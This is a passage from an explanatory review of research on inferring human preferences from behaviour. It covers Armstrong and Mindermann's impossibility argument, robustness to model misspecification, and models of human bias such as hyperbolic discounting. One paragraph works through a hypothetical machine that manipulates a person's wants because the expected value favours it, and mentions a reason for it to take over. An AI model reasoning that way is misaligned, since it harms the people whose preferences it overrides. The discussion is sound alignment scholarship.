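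The size of c matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so 200 bits correspond to a factor of about 10⁶⁰. If the sensible pair happened to be the simplest, Occam's razor could still favour it overwhelmingly. One of the NeurIPS reviewers similarly complained that the result isn't very impressive without an upper limit on c. If reversing both signs takes ten extra bits, the prior favours the original over its negation by about a thousand to one. But that advantage depends on the language, and could reverse in one where minimising is the basic operation.

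The argument therefore also requires the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the simplest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. By "sensible" they mean consistent with human judgements about rationality. Nobody has formalised those judgements, so the support they offer for the conjecture is mostly qualitative.

They argue first that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an error known as anchoring. The pair has to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, rather than just mention anchoring. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because they describe people who are always right or always wrong.

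They also argue that much of this detail isn't in the behaviour. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently. Within one culture, people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Any division into wants and errors would therefore reflect the background of whoever made it, as well as the person it describes. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for making the division.

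The argument from detail is weaker than it looks. It works only if the sensible pair is more complex than the complete policy, which is itself extremely complex because it covers every situation a person could face. If the brain really does produce behaviour by pursuing goals with flawed planning, the shortest program for the policy may already contain both parts, and listing them separately would add very little to its length. The argument from disagreement is better because it gives a reason to think that the dividing line is extra information, but it doesn't show that the shortest program lacks such a line.

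The reviewers disagreed on this point. The one who complained about the constant had also called the complexity claim a strong, unjustified assumption, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Another objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without including experiments with people.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. One suggestion is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The greedy pair looks slow, because finding the best action means running the whole policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by adding a few lines of code that recognise a greedy reward function and run the policy only once. Penalising only complicated reward functions doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and penalising only complicated behavioural models doesn't rule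 out the greedy one. Another option is to require both parts to be about equally complex, but a pair that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half might meet that requirement.

The same argument applies to physics, where anyone can invent absurd theories that fit all the data, but for most purposes it does no harm there. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, considers a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever favour Einstein's theory over this one, but an engineer who believes in the angels will build the same satellites as one who believes Einstein.

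With preferences, the choice between explanations does matter, because a machine that serves people acts on their preferences, and behaviour doesn't settle what those are. In a comment on the same post, a reader describes someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. Perhaps the person would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. Or perhaps they want heroin, as their behaviour after trying it would suggest, and avoid it by mistake. Both explanations can predict everything the person does, but a machine acting on the second would supply the heroin.

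### Would more data help?

Amin and Singh proved that watching a perfectly rational person in several environments removes most of the ambiguity about their reward function. But if the person might make mistakes, watching them in more environments doesn't separate those mistakes from what they want. The policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already covers every situation, so both the greedy and indifferent pairs still fit whatever the person does on a new road network. The greedy pair explains each action as the one the person is rewarded for, while the indifferent pair has them acting the same way whatever their reward function is.

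Observing new trips wouldn't distinguish the two drivers from the start of this section either. Suppose a trip offers a choice between a 28-minute route with no turns and a 15-minute route with two turns. The driver who dislikes turns counts the second route as 25 minutes, and the mistaken driver expects it to take 25 minutes, so both would choose it.

A better experiment would be to put up a sign showing the true travel times. Switching to A would then suggest that the driver had held a false belief, while staying with B would suggest a dislike of turns. This evidence is useful only if the observer assumes that the driver believes the sign and is willing to act on it. The driver might stay with B because they distrust the sign, or switch despite disliking turns because they tend to do what signs suggest. The experiment replaces an assumption about the driver's beliefs with one about how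 those beliefs change, which is often easier to defend.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without the formal argument. His essay in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because the setup removes every practical obstacle, yet he considers it far from solved.

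Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of the person's errors to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair", but predictive accuracy gives no guidance on how to build it. Christiano also doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely.

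Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people are approximately rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. The two-trip example is such a task. The ambiguity is still there, but it does little harm because the mistaken driver loses only four minutes on trip 1. In Christiano's harder cases, such as designing a city or running a company, nobody can assume that the errors are small.

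Separating a person's wants from their errors becomes riskier if the machine can also influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows shoppers manipulative advertisements. If the system assumes that shoppers are rational, it will conclude that those who buy the product really like it. But the shoppers may want the same things as before, and the advertisement may have overridden their judgement.

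Even a small doubt about which explanation is right can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a person living normally achieves a value of 50. A machine could manipulate the person into wanting something very easy, which would score 100 by the new wants and 48 by the old ones. If the machine gives the new wants a 10 per cent chance of being the real ones, the expected value of manipulation is (0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 48) = 53.2. This is more than 50, so the machine manipulates the person. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if the person is irrational to begin with, a machine has a reason to take over even when its model of what they want is exactly right.

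### The assumptions that people share

The most obvious objection is that people work out every day what others want, and often agree about it. If a driver avoided turns, most passengers would quickly guess whether the driver disliked turning or was mistaken about the traffic.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorems apply to human observers too. If people do infer each other's preferences successfully, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Another follow-up, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, defines a normative assumption as anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs. By this definition, both "people are fully rational" and the noisily rational model that most algorithms use are normative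 assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an invented poker player, Alice, to show how much inferred preferences depend on such assumptions. Alice has a full house and must call or fold. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Her choice fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the cards.

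An observer could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Most people would consider that enough to tell what she wants, because they assume that she wants roughly the same thing from one hand to the next and acts sensibly on what she knows. *Figuring out what Alice wants* points out that without such assumptions, an Alice who loves Bob could act exactly like the one who loves money, though she wouldn't be human as people normally understand it. The post concludes that learning people's values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", since researchers only need to extract the assumptions that people already make.

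Reading Alice's mind directly might also help. If a computer program made her decisions, one version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it is high, while another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it is low. Reading the program would distinguish the two only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represented that chance. A brain has no such labels, so an observer with a perfect model of Alice's brain would still have to decide which parts of it represent wants.

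It is uncertain how much people agree about which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite people's agreement as evidence of shared assumptions, and people's disagreement as evidence that no simple rule underlies those assumptions. Both can be true if people agree about plain cases, such as a driver who misses an exit, and disagree about gambles or diets. But the shared assumptions would then be least helpful in the disputed cases, where an observer most needs help.

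Another proposal is to derive the assumptions from evolution. Behaviour that looks irrational today may have been a good use of a limited brain in the conditions in which people evolved, and an observer could use this to work out which errors to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It also requires human goals to roughly match what evolution selected for, which they say is certainly false. Christiano similarly suggests that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people want a machine to pursue for them.

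In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues defend a version that doesn't depend on what evolution selected for. They start from resource rationality, the theory that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. Habits, for example, save people the time and effort of planning. An observer who accepts this theory gives more weight to choices that people made after long deliberation, and expects errors mainly where thinking takes a lot of time or effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which a preference for simplicity does not.

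It does exclude some of the absurd pairs. Working out which route is best and then taking the worst one saves no effort, so the negated pair becomes very implausible. The greedy pair is harder to exclude because its driver hardly plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, an unrestricted utility function could assign a value of one to that exact sequence of purchases. An observer therefore has to assume limits on what people can want as well as on how they think.

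Resource rationality doesn't settle the two-trip example either. Counting turns is an easy way to guess how long a route will take, so a driver with little time to plan might well believe that turns are slow. But such a driver might also dislike turns. Resource rationality is also a normative assumption itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend it partly because it tries to make sense of people as rational creatures. That is a reason for choosing to see people in a certain way, and it couldn't have been learned from any record of behaviour.

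Some later researchers avoid the problem by finding situations in which they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. The researchers fixed the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how servers believe the direction of a serve affects their chances. For the driver, this would mean finding a trip on which only time matters, such as a race to the airport. If the driver still avoids turns, the likely reason is a false belief.

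In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and what mistakes they make. They instead train a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known. They prove that with enough examples the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use. But if researchers get the examples by giving people a task and recording its goal as the reward, they assume that those people really pursued that goal. People may also behave differently when nobody has assigned them a goal, as a driver told to hurry in a study might on an ordinary morning.

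Asking people directly would be another source of labels. But *Normative assumptions* notes that people sometimes lie and are often biased about themselves, so even treating stated regret as accurate is a normative assumption.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate preferences and errors together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They study language models playing games about shared resources, where a player may cooperate out of concern for the other player or because it is mistaken about what that player will do. They fix the form of both preferences and errors in advance. They describe preferences by the weights on a few outcomes, such as inequality and the player's own payoff, and errors by a few tendencies, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the last action.

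Abels and colleagues found that this joint model predicted new choices better than a model that assumed optimal planning, and that models fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. These results are good evidence that the language models don't plan optimally. They can't confirm that the joint model separates preferences from errors correctly, because reversing the signs of both parts would leave every prediction unchanged.

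## How wrong is the answer when the model of the person is slightly wrong?

Every behavioural model is an approximation, so the inferred reward function will contain some error even if the model is nearly right. A person's repeated mistakes cause the most trouble, because they look just like preferences.

Suppose a driver can get to work by the motorway or the high street.

| Route | First stretch | Second stretch | Total |
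|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 16 minutes |
| High street | 4 minutes | 14 minutes | 18 minutes |

The driver wants only a short trip but pays too little attention to the second stretch and counts each minute there as half a minute. The motorway then feels like 13 minutes and the high street like 11. If each minute lowers a route's value by 0.25 and the noise scale is 1, the driver takes the high street on 62 per cent of trips.

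An observer who assumes that the driver weighs both stretches equally expects only 38 per cent, and concludes that the driver likes the high street enough to spend four extra minutes on it. An app that acts on this conclusion will always recommend the high street, which adds two minutes per trip.

More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Under the assumed model, each trip along the high street multiplies the odds of a four-minute liking versus no liking by 1.65, and each trip on the motorway divides them by 1.65. After ten trips, six of them on the high street, the odds are less than three to one. After 100 trips, 62 on the high street, they are about 160,000 to one.

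The size of the error depends on how much the driver neglects the second stretch.

| Weight on each minute of the second stretch | Trips on the high street | Inferred liking for the high street | Recommended route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | None | Motorway |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.8 minutes | Motorway |
| 0.75 | 50% | 2 minutes | Either |
| 0.5 | 62% | 4 minutes | High street |

The error in the inferred preference grows in proportion to the error in the model, but the recommendation becomes wrong only when the weight falls below 0.75.

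*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, suggests that a wrong model of a person does more harm than the irrationality it leaves out. They simulated people with various irrationalities in random Markov decision processes and in a driving environment. One observer was given each person's irrationality, while a second always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption affected accuracy far more than which irrationality the person had. In one case, a simulated person who looked at most four steps ahead went to the only reward within that range. The second observer inferred that a reward further away couldn't be much better.

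### Which errors leave the answer intact

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate. Let f be the observer's behavioural model and g the rule that the person really follows, so that a person with reward function R behaves according to g(R). The observer looks for a reward function R̂ that explains this behaviour under f. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if

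f(R̂) = g(R) implies R̂ ≡ R

where ≡ means that the two reward functions are equivalent for the observer's purpose. The definition has three further conditions. The two rules must differ, f must be able to produce every behaviour that g can, and f must give an equivalent answer when it is correct. The last condition excludes flukes in which the person's rule happens to avoid the blind spots of the observer's model.

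Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person's most frequent actions are exactly the best ones | Only a wrong noise level |
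| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong noise level |
| Always optimal | None | None |

The first entry also requires the person to take every action at least occasionally. This entry explains why small errors did not change the app's recommendation in the high-street example. As long as the driver takes the motorway more often than not, the observer identifies it as the better route, even while misjudging how much the driver likes the high street.

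Recovering the full ranking is harder. In the earlier route example, the observer calculated that B is 1.5 worse than A and C is 3.7 worse, so always taking B is better than tossing a coin between A and C. If the true noise scale is 2, both gaps double and the comparison stays the same. But if the driver's slips follow some other rule, C might be only 2.5 worse than A. The coin toss would then be better than B, so the observer would have ranked those two options wrongly despite identifying the best route.

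The two noisily rational models are not interchangeable either. Suppose one road leads to two routes worth −10.3 each, and another leads to a single route worth −10. A driver who fits the maximum causal entropy model takes the first road on 60 per cent of trips because it offers two ways to continue. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly conclude that the routes along the first road are better.

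The optimality model fails because it uses only the set of actions the person takes, and every change in that set implies different best policies. Under this model, a person who occasionally takes a wrong exit will seem to find that exit as good as the right one. The noisily rational models use the exact frequency of each action, which is more detail than an observer needs to find the best policy, so some of that detail can be wrong without doing harm.

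### Measuring the distance between reward functions

These results treat an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. To say how wrong it is, an observer needs a way to measure the distance between the two. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the person's preferences. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers but reverses every preference.

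Skalse and Abate calculate the distance in three steps:

1. They remove any differences due to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, by replacing each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in these ways.
2. They divide each result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. They take half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

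For a single choice between three routes, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. If the routes take 10, 12 and 17 minutes and the driver cares only about time, the rewards −10, −12 and −17 become 3, 1 and −4. The second step divides these by their length as a vector, which is √26, or about 5.1. The table shows how far several mistaken answers are from the truth.

| Inferred rewards | What is wrong | Distance |
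|---|---|---|
| −20, −24, −34 | Only the scale | 0 |
| −12, −10, −17 | The best two routes are swapped | 0.28 |
| −10, −17, −12 | The worst two routes are swapped | 0.69 |
| −17, −15, −10 | Every preference is reversed | 1 |

Swapping the worst two routes leaves the app's recommendation right, yet it counts as a larger error than swapping the best two, because the distance reflects every choice a machine might have to make. If the 10-minute route closes, the app will send the driver on the 17-minute route instead of the 12-minute one, which loses five minutes, while swapping the best two routes loses only two minutes.

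The distance limits regret. Suppose a machine changes from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good according to the inferred reward function R₂. The loss under the true reward function R₁ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × d(R₁, R₂) × (max J₁ − min J₁)

where d is the distance, U is a constant for the environment, and the last factor is the difference between the best and worst policies. Skalse and Abate also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some such change would be costly. Any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

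### Small errors that produce large distances

Even if a behavioural model always predicts nearly the right choice probabilities, the reward function inferred with it can be far from correct. Skalse and Abate prove that a model avoids this problem only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour. No continuous model meets this condition, and both noisily rational models are continuous.

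For example, a driver who finds route A better than B by 0.01 takes it on 50.25 per cent of trips, while a driver who finds it worse by 0.01 takes it on 49.75 per cent. Their preferences are opposite, so the distance between them is 1. A tiny error in the model or limited data could lead an observer to confuse the two drivers. Even 10,000 trips leave a standard error of half a percentage point.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance measures loss as a share of what is at stake, and these drivers have almost nothing at stake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions close to zero, which few people are likely to have, and they suggest excluding them.

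Their results on wrong parameters are harder to dismiss. If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, unless the person's actions have no effect on where they end up. The same is true if the observer's transition probabilities differ at all from the ones the person acts on, as they do for the commuter who overestimates tailbacks. These results also apply to any model in which potential shaping or S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, so a more realistic model of human error could easily have the same weakness.

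The reason is the ambiguity described earlier. In potential shaping, for example, the loan and its repayment cancel at only one discount factor, so even a small error in that factor can leave a very large remainder. Assuming that the person's reward function has no such loans doesn't solve the problem, because the observer could still infer a reward function that has them.

### When the error stays in proportion

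*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches both a pessimistic and an optimistic conclusion. The paper describes the reward function by a few parameters θ, estimated by maximum likelihood, and measures reward error as the squared difference between the inferred and true parameters. It measures model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of choice probabilities agree and grows as they differ more.

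The pessimistic result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by as little as they like, in every state and for every possible value of the parameters θ. The recorded actions are the most likely ones for this person, yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible value.

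In one example, a person chooses a setting between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low settings and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The person is Boltzmann-rational with one exception: if θ is below 0.001, they overrate a tiny range of settings around 1, which makes them a billion times more likely to choose each setting in that range. The observer's model leaves out this exception, so if the record contains only the setting 1, the observer will infer that θ is near 1 when it is near 0. Yet if the range is a trillionth of the scale wide, the exception affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, so the model is almost exactly right.

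Such a person is very contrived. The quirk has to sit precisely on the recorded actions, and the person has to be very unlikely to choose settings just beside them. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases, and prove that under these conditions

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average on the right covers only the states that the person visits and the true value of θ. The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better.

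The high-street example behaves this way if the observer considers a limited range of likings. The squared error in the inferred liking, measured in units of value, is about eight times the divergence, whether the driver gives the second stretch a weight of 0.9 or 0.5. But the condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

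They also bound the divergence caused by two common errors, false beliefs about transitions and excessive discounting. For false beliefs, the bound is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (error in beliefs)

This shows that the divergence shrinks as the error shrinks, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, with five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound multiplies the error in beliefs by 75,000.

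Their experiments give a better idea of how large the errors are. The gridworlds measure eight squares by four and contain a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava that traps the player for no reward. Moves go astray 30 per cent of the time. The observer has to infer only the value of the goal. Some simulated players underestimate the chance of going astray, so they head for the goal too readily and the observer overestimates its value. Others discount the future too heavily and settle for the waypoint, so the observer underestimates the goal's value. In all three layouts, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value.

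The second set of experiments uses Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer has to infer where the pad is. The simulated players either misjudged the engines' power or were still learning the game. The error again grew no faster than the divergence.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer's model was a mixture of this human policy and a near-optimal one. As the human policy's share increased, the error in the inferred position fell, and no small error in the model produced a very large error in the inferred reward.

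This test is easy because the mixture moves straight towards the correct model, whereas real improvements to a behavioural model may correct one bias but not another. The observer also had only one number to infer in every experiment.

That restriction explains most of the apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate. An observer who only has to infer the value of a goal can't infer a reward function full of loans and repayments, however wrong the discount factor is. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They also object that differences between parameters are a poor guide to differences between preferences, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. These objections are fair, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to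 catastrophically bad inferences. Hong and colleagues also don't bound regret, because some new environments could magnify even a small error in the reward.

The optimistic result is therefore the better guide when an observer knows most of the reward function and needs to estimate a few weights, such as how much a driver dislikes an extra minute or an extra turn. The pessimistic theorems matter more when the reward function is very flexible. A model with a separate adjustment for every road segment, like the one in Google Maps, is closer to the flexible case, although its penalty on large adjustments makes extreme answers less likely. Later work doesn't always report both results. Schwarzer and colleagues, for example, cite Hong and colleagues only for the worst-case result.

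### Options the person didn't have

An observer can describe a person's reasoning perfectly and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

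Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the robot's assumed set of options overlaps with the real one, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They ran 24 simulated trials of each type across four 20-by-20 gridworlds with varying amounts of lava. The simulated person picked the best path from their real options, and the robot used that path to infer the penalties for lava and for each step. Regret is how much worse the robot did than it would have done had it known the real options, so it is negative when the robot did better.

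| Robot's assumed options | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did. The first two averages mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same path from either set, exchanging the real set and the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain. The expected regret is then exactly zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

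The last type is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. For example, a van driver whose only routes take 40 and 45 minutes will take the 40-minute one. An observer who thinks the alternatives took 20 and 25 minutes will infer that the driver enjoys long trips, when in fact the driver prefers short ones. The highest regret in a single trial was 24.7, and a few such cases account for most of the average. With a standard deviation of 6.4 over 24 trials, the average is very uncertain.

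Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake in a fifth gridworld. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end of a task. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. It therefore interpreted the person's long route through some lava as a deliberate choice, and its regret was 0.666.

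The researchers suggest that robots assume a large set of options, since this makes the worst type of error less likely. This is sensible but can still go wrong, because a robot that assumes every road is open will misread the driver of the tall van.

### Information missing from the record

The record may also leave out something that the person knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Standard inverse reinforcement learning will infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose badly a quarter of the time. A machine that corrected this supposed mistake would give the wrong treatment to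 every patient with low blood pressure.

Adding noise to the behavioural model doesn't help, because it only gives the observer a way to dismiss the doctors' good decisions as slips. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and ask how much information must be missing for that to be true. Their method has two phases. The first fits a single reward function to all the recorded decisions in the usual way. The second keeps this function fixed and adds a separate adjustment for each patient, making the adjustments as small as possible while still explaining the decisions to a chosen level of accuracy:

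minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖, subject to (mismatch between recorded and optimal actions) ≤ ζ

Here zₙ is the adjustment for patient n and ζ is the mismatch the researchers will accept. Each adjustment raises or lowers the reward of particular treatments for patients in similar recorded conditions. It counts once per patient, however many decisions it affects, because it represents one set of missing information.

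Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and records from intensive care. They report that the adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of missing information, and that leaving out unimportant details had little effect. The adjustments also separated cases according to the hidden facts behind the decisions. The method doesn't recover the missing facts, but a large total adjustment is a sign that researchers should collect better data or treat their conclusions cautiously.

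The warning depends on trusting the doctors. If some doctors choose badly, the method will attribute their mistakes to information that never existed. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the data fit both explanations, and that researchers must decide whether they trust the records or the doctors more.

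## Can a model of human error be built or learned?

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone what people want and what mistakes they make, so a model of human error needs information from elsewhere. Some researchers draw on the many common errors catalogued in psychology. Others study people doing tasks whose goals are already known, or assume a limit on how bad a person's choices can be.

### Writing known biases into the model

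Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, assume that people's errors take a few known forms, and infer the strength of each one together with the person's preferences. Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by

1/(1 + kd)

where a larger k means more impatience. This weight falls steeply at first and then levels off, so people can change their minds as a reward gets close. With k = 1 and one step per day, $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days (3.4 against 3.2). But when the thirtieth day comes, $100 now is worth far more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55). Exponential discounting, which most models use, never produces such a reversal.

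In one of their examples, Alice walks through a small town that has a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. She sets out along the shortest route to the café, which passes the more distant donut branch, and stops at that branch to eat. An observer who assumes consistent planning can only explain this as noise, because someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer branch.

Hyperbolic discounting is a better explanation. Suppose k is 1, Alice values donuts at 10 and a meal at the café at 19, and the walks take the times below.

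| Place | Minutes from home | Value when she sets out | Value after four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut branch | 4 | 2.0 | – |
| Further donut branch | 5 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Café | 7 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Alice prefers the café when she leaves home, but prefers donuts when she is a minute from the donut shop. Evans and colleagues call her naive, because she plans as if she will never change her mind. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, which means she foresees the temptation. She reaches the café by an eight-minute detour that avoids the shop. The longer walk lowers the café's value to 2.1, which is still higher than the value of the nearer donut branch.

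An observer who sees Alice's walk and knows that k is 1 and donuts are worth 10 can conclude that the café is worth between 16 and 20. If it were worth less, Alice would have gone straight to the nearer donut branch, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the further one. With k = 2, the range is 16.7 to 23.3. Since the observer usually doesn't know k, the method ranks many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and planner type by how well they explain the walk.

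False beliefs add more possible explanations of behaviour. If Beth's detour also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have gone there for noodles, thinking it was open, and then settled for the café. The method does not rule this out unless the observer knows what Beth believed.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw the walker choose the café on two earlier outings, then rated four explanations of a new walk. They preferred explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. Another 71 people, who hadn't seen the earlier outings, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model gave its highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation.

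In the last experiment, a walker ate donuts on two outings and went to the café on one. A model that leaves out inconsistent discounting infers that the walker prefers donuts, while one that includes it gives a 59 per cent probability that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent also chose the café, but that is only 27 people against 23, a margin that could easily be chance.

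Agreement with human judges suggests that the model captures how people explain each other's behaviour, but people could share a wrong assumption. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs another standard. The model also covers only the errors its designers thought of. Someone who stopped at the donut shop because a friend waved from inside would appear to have given in to temptation.

Later researchers have added other biases in the same way. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) present a method for inferring from people's actions which objects they tend to notice or overlook. They tested it on artificial agents in driving scenarios recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. This is evidence that the computation is feasible in realistic traffic, but not that the method works on human drivers.

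### What inconsistent discounting hides

Even unlimited data would leave a lot unknown about someone who discounts hyperbolically. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (+30). At either of the first two steps, the person can go home instead for a reward of 0.

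With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home seems better. A naive planner buys the membership but doesn't use it, while a sophisticated planner never buys it. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute planner, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

They then add noise to the choices and work out which reward functions an observer can't tell apart, even knowing the type of planner, the value of k and the noise scale. These functions differ only by a version of potential shaping adapted to how the person plans. For instance, two noisy, naive planners with the rewards below would behave identically.

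| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Chance of buying the membership | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of exercising after buying it | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan if the future counts in full | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

An app should encourage the first person to exercise. The second person likes having a membership but slightly dislikes exercise and does not benefit from exercising, so the app should leave them alone.

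Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where each episode ends within a fixed number of steps, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the discounting behind that behaviour gives the next step the same weight as exponential discounting does.

Evans and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity by attaching rewards only to a few restaurants. An observer of the gym could similarly assume that nobody enjoys buying a membership for its own sake, which would rule out the second person. That assumption comes from general knowledge about people, not the record of visits. Even with the right reward function, the observer must still decide whether the plan made at home or the one made at the gym reflects what the person wants.

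### Learning how people plan

Nobody can list every human error in advance, so one approach is to learn the errors from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) represents a person's way of planning as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training adjusts the network until the policy matches the person's behaviour when the rewards are known, or adjusts the rewards when the network is already trained.

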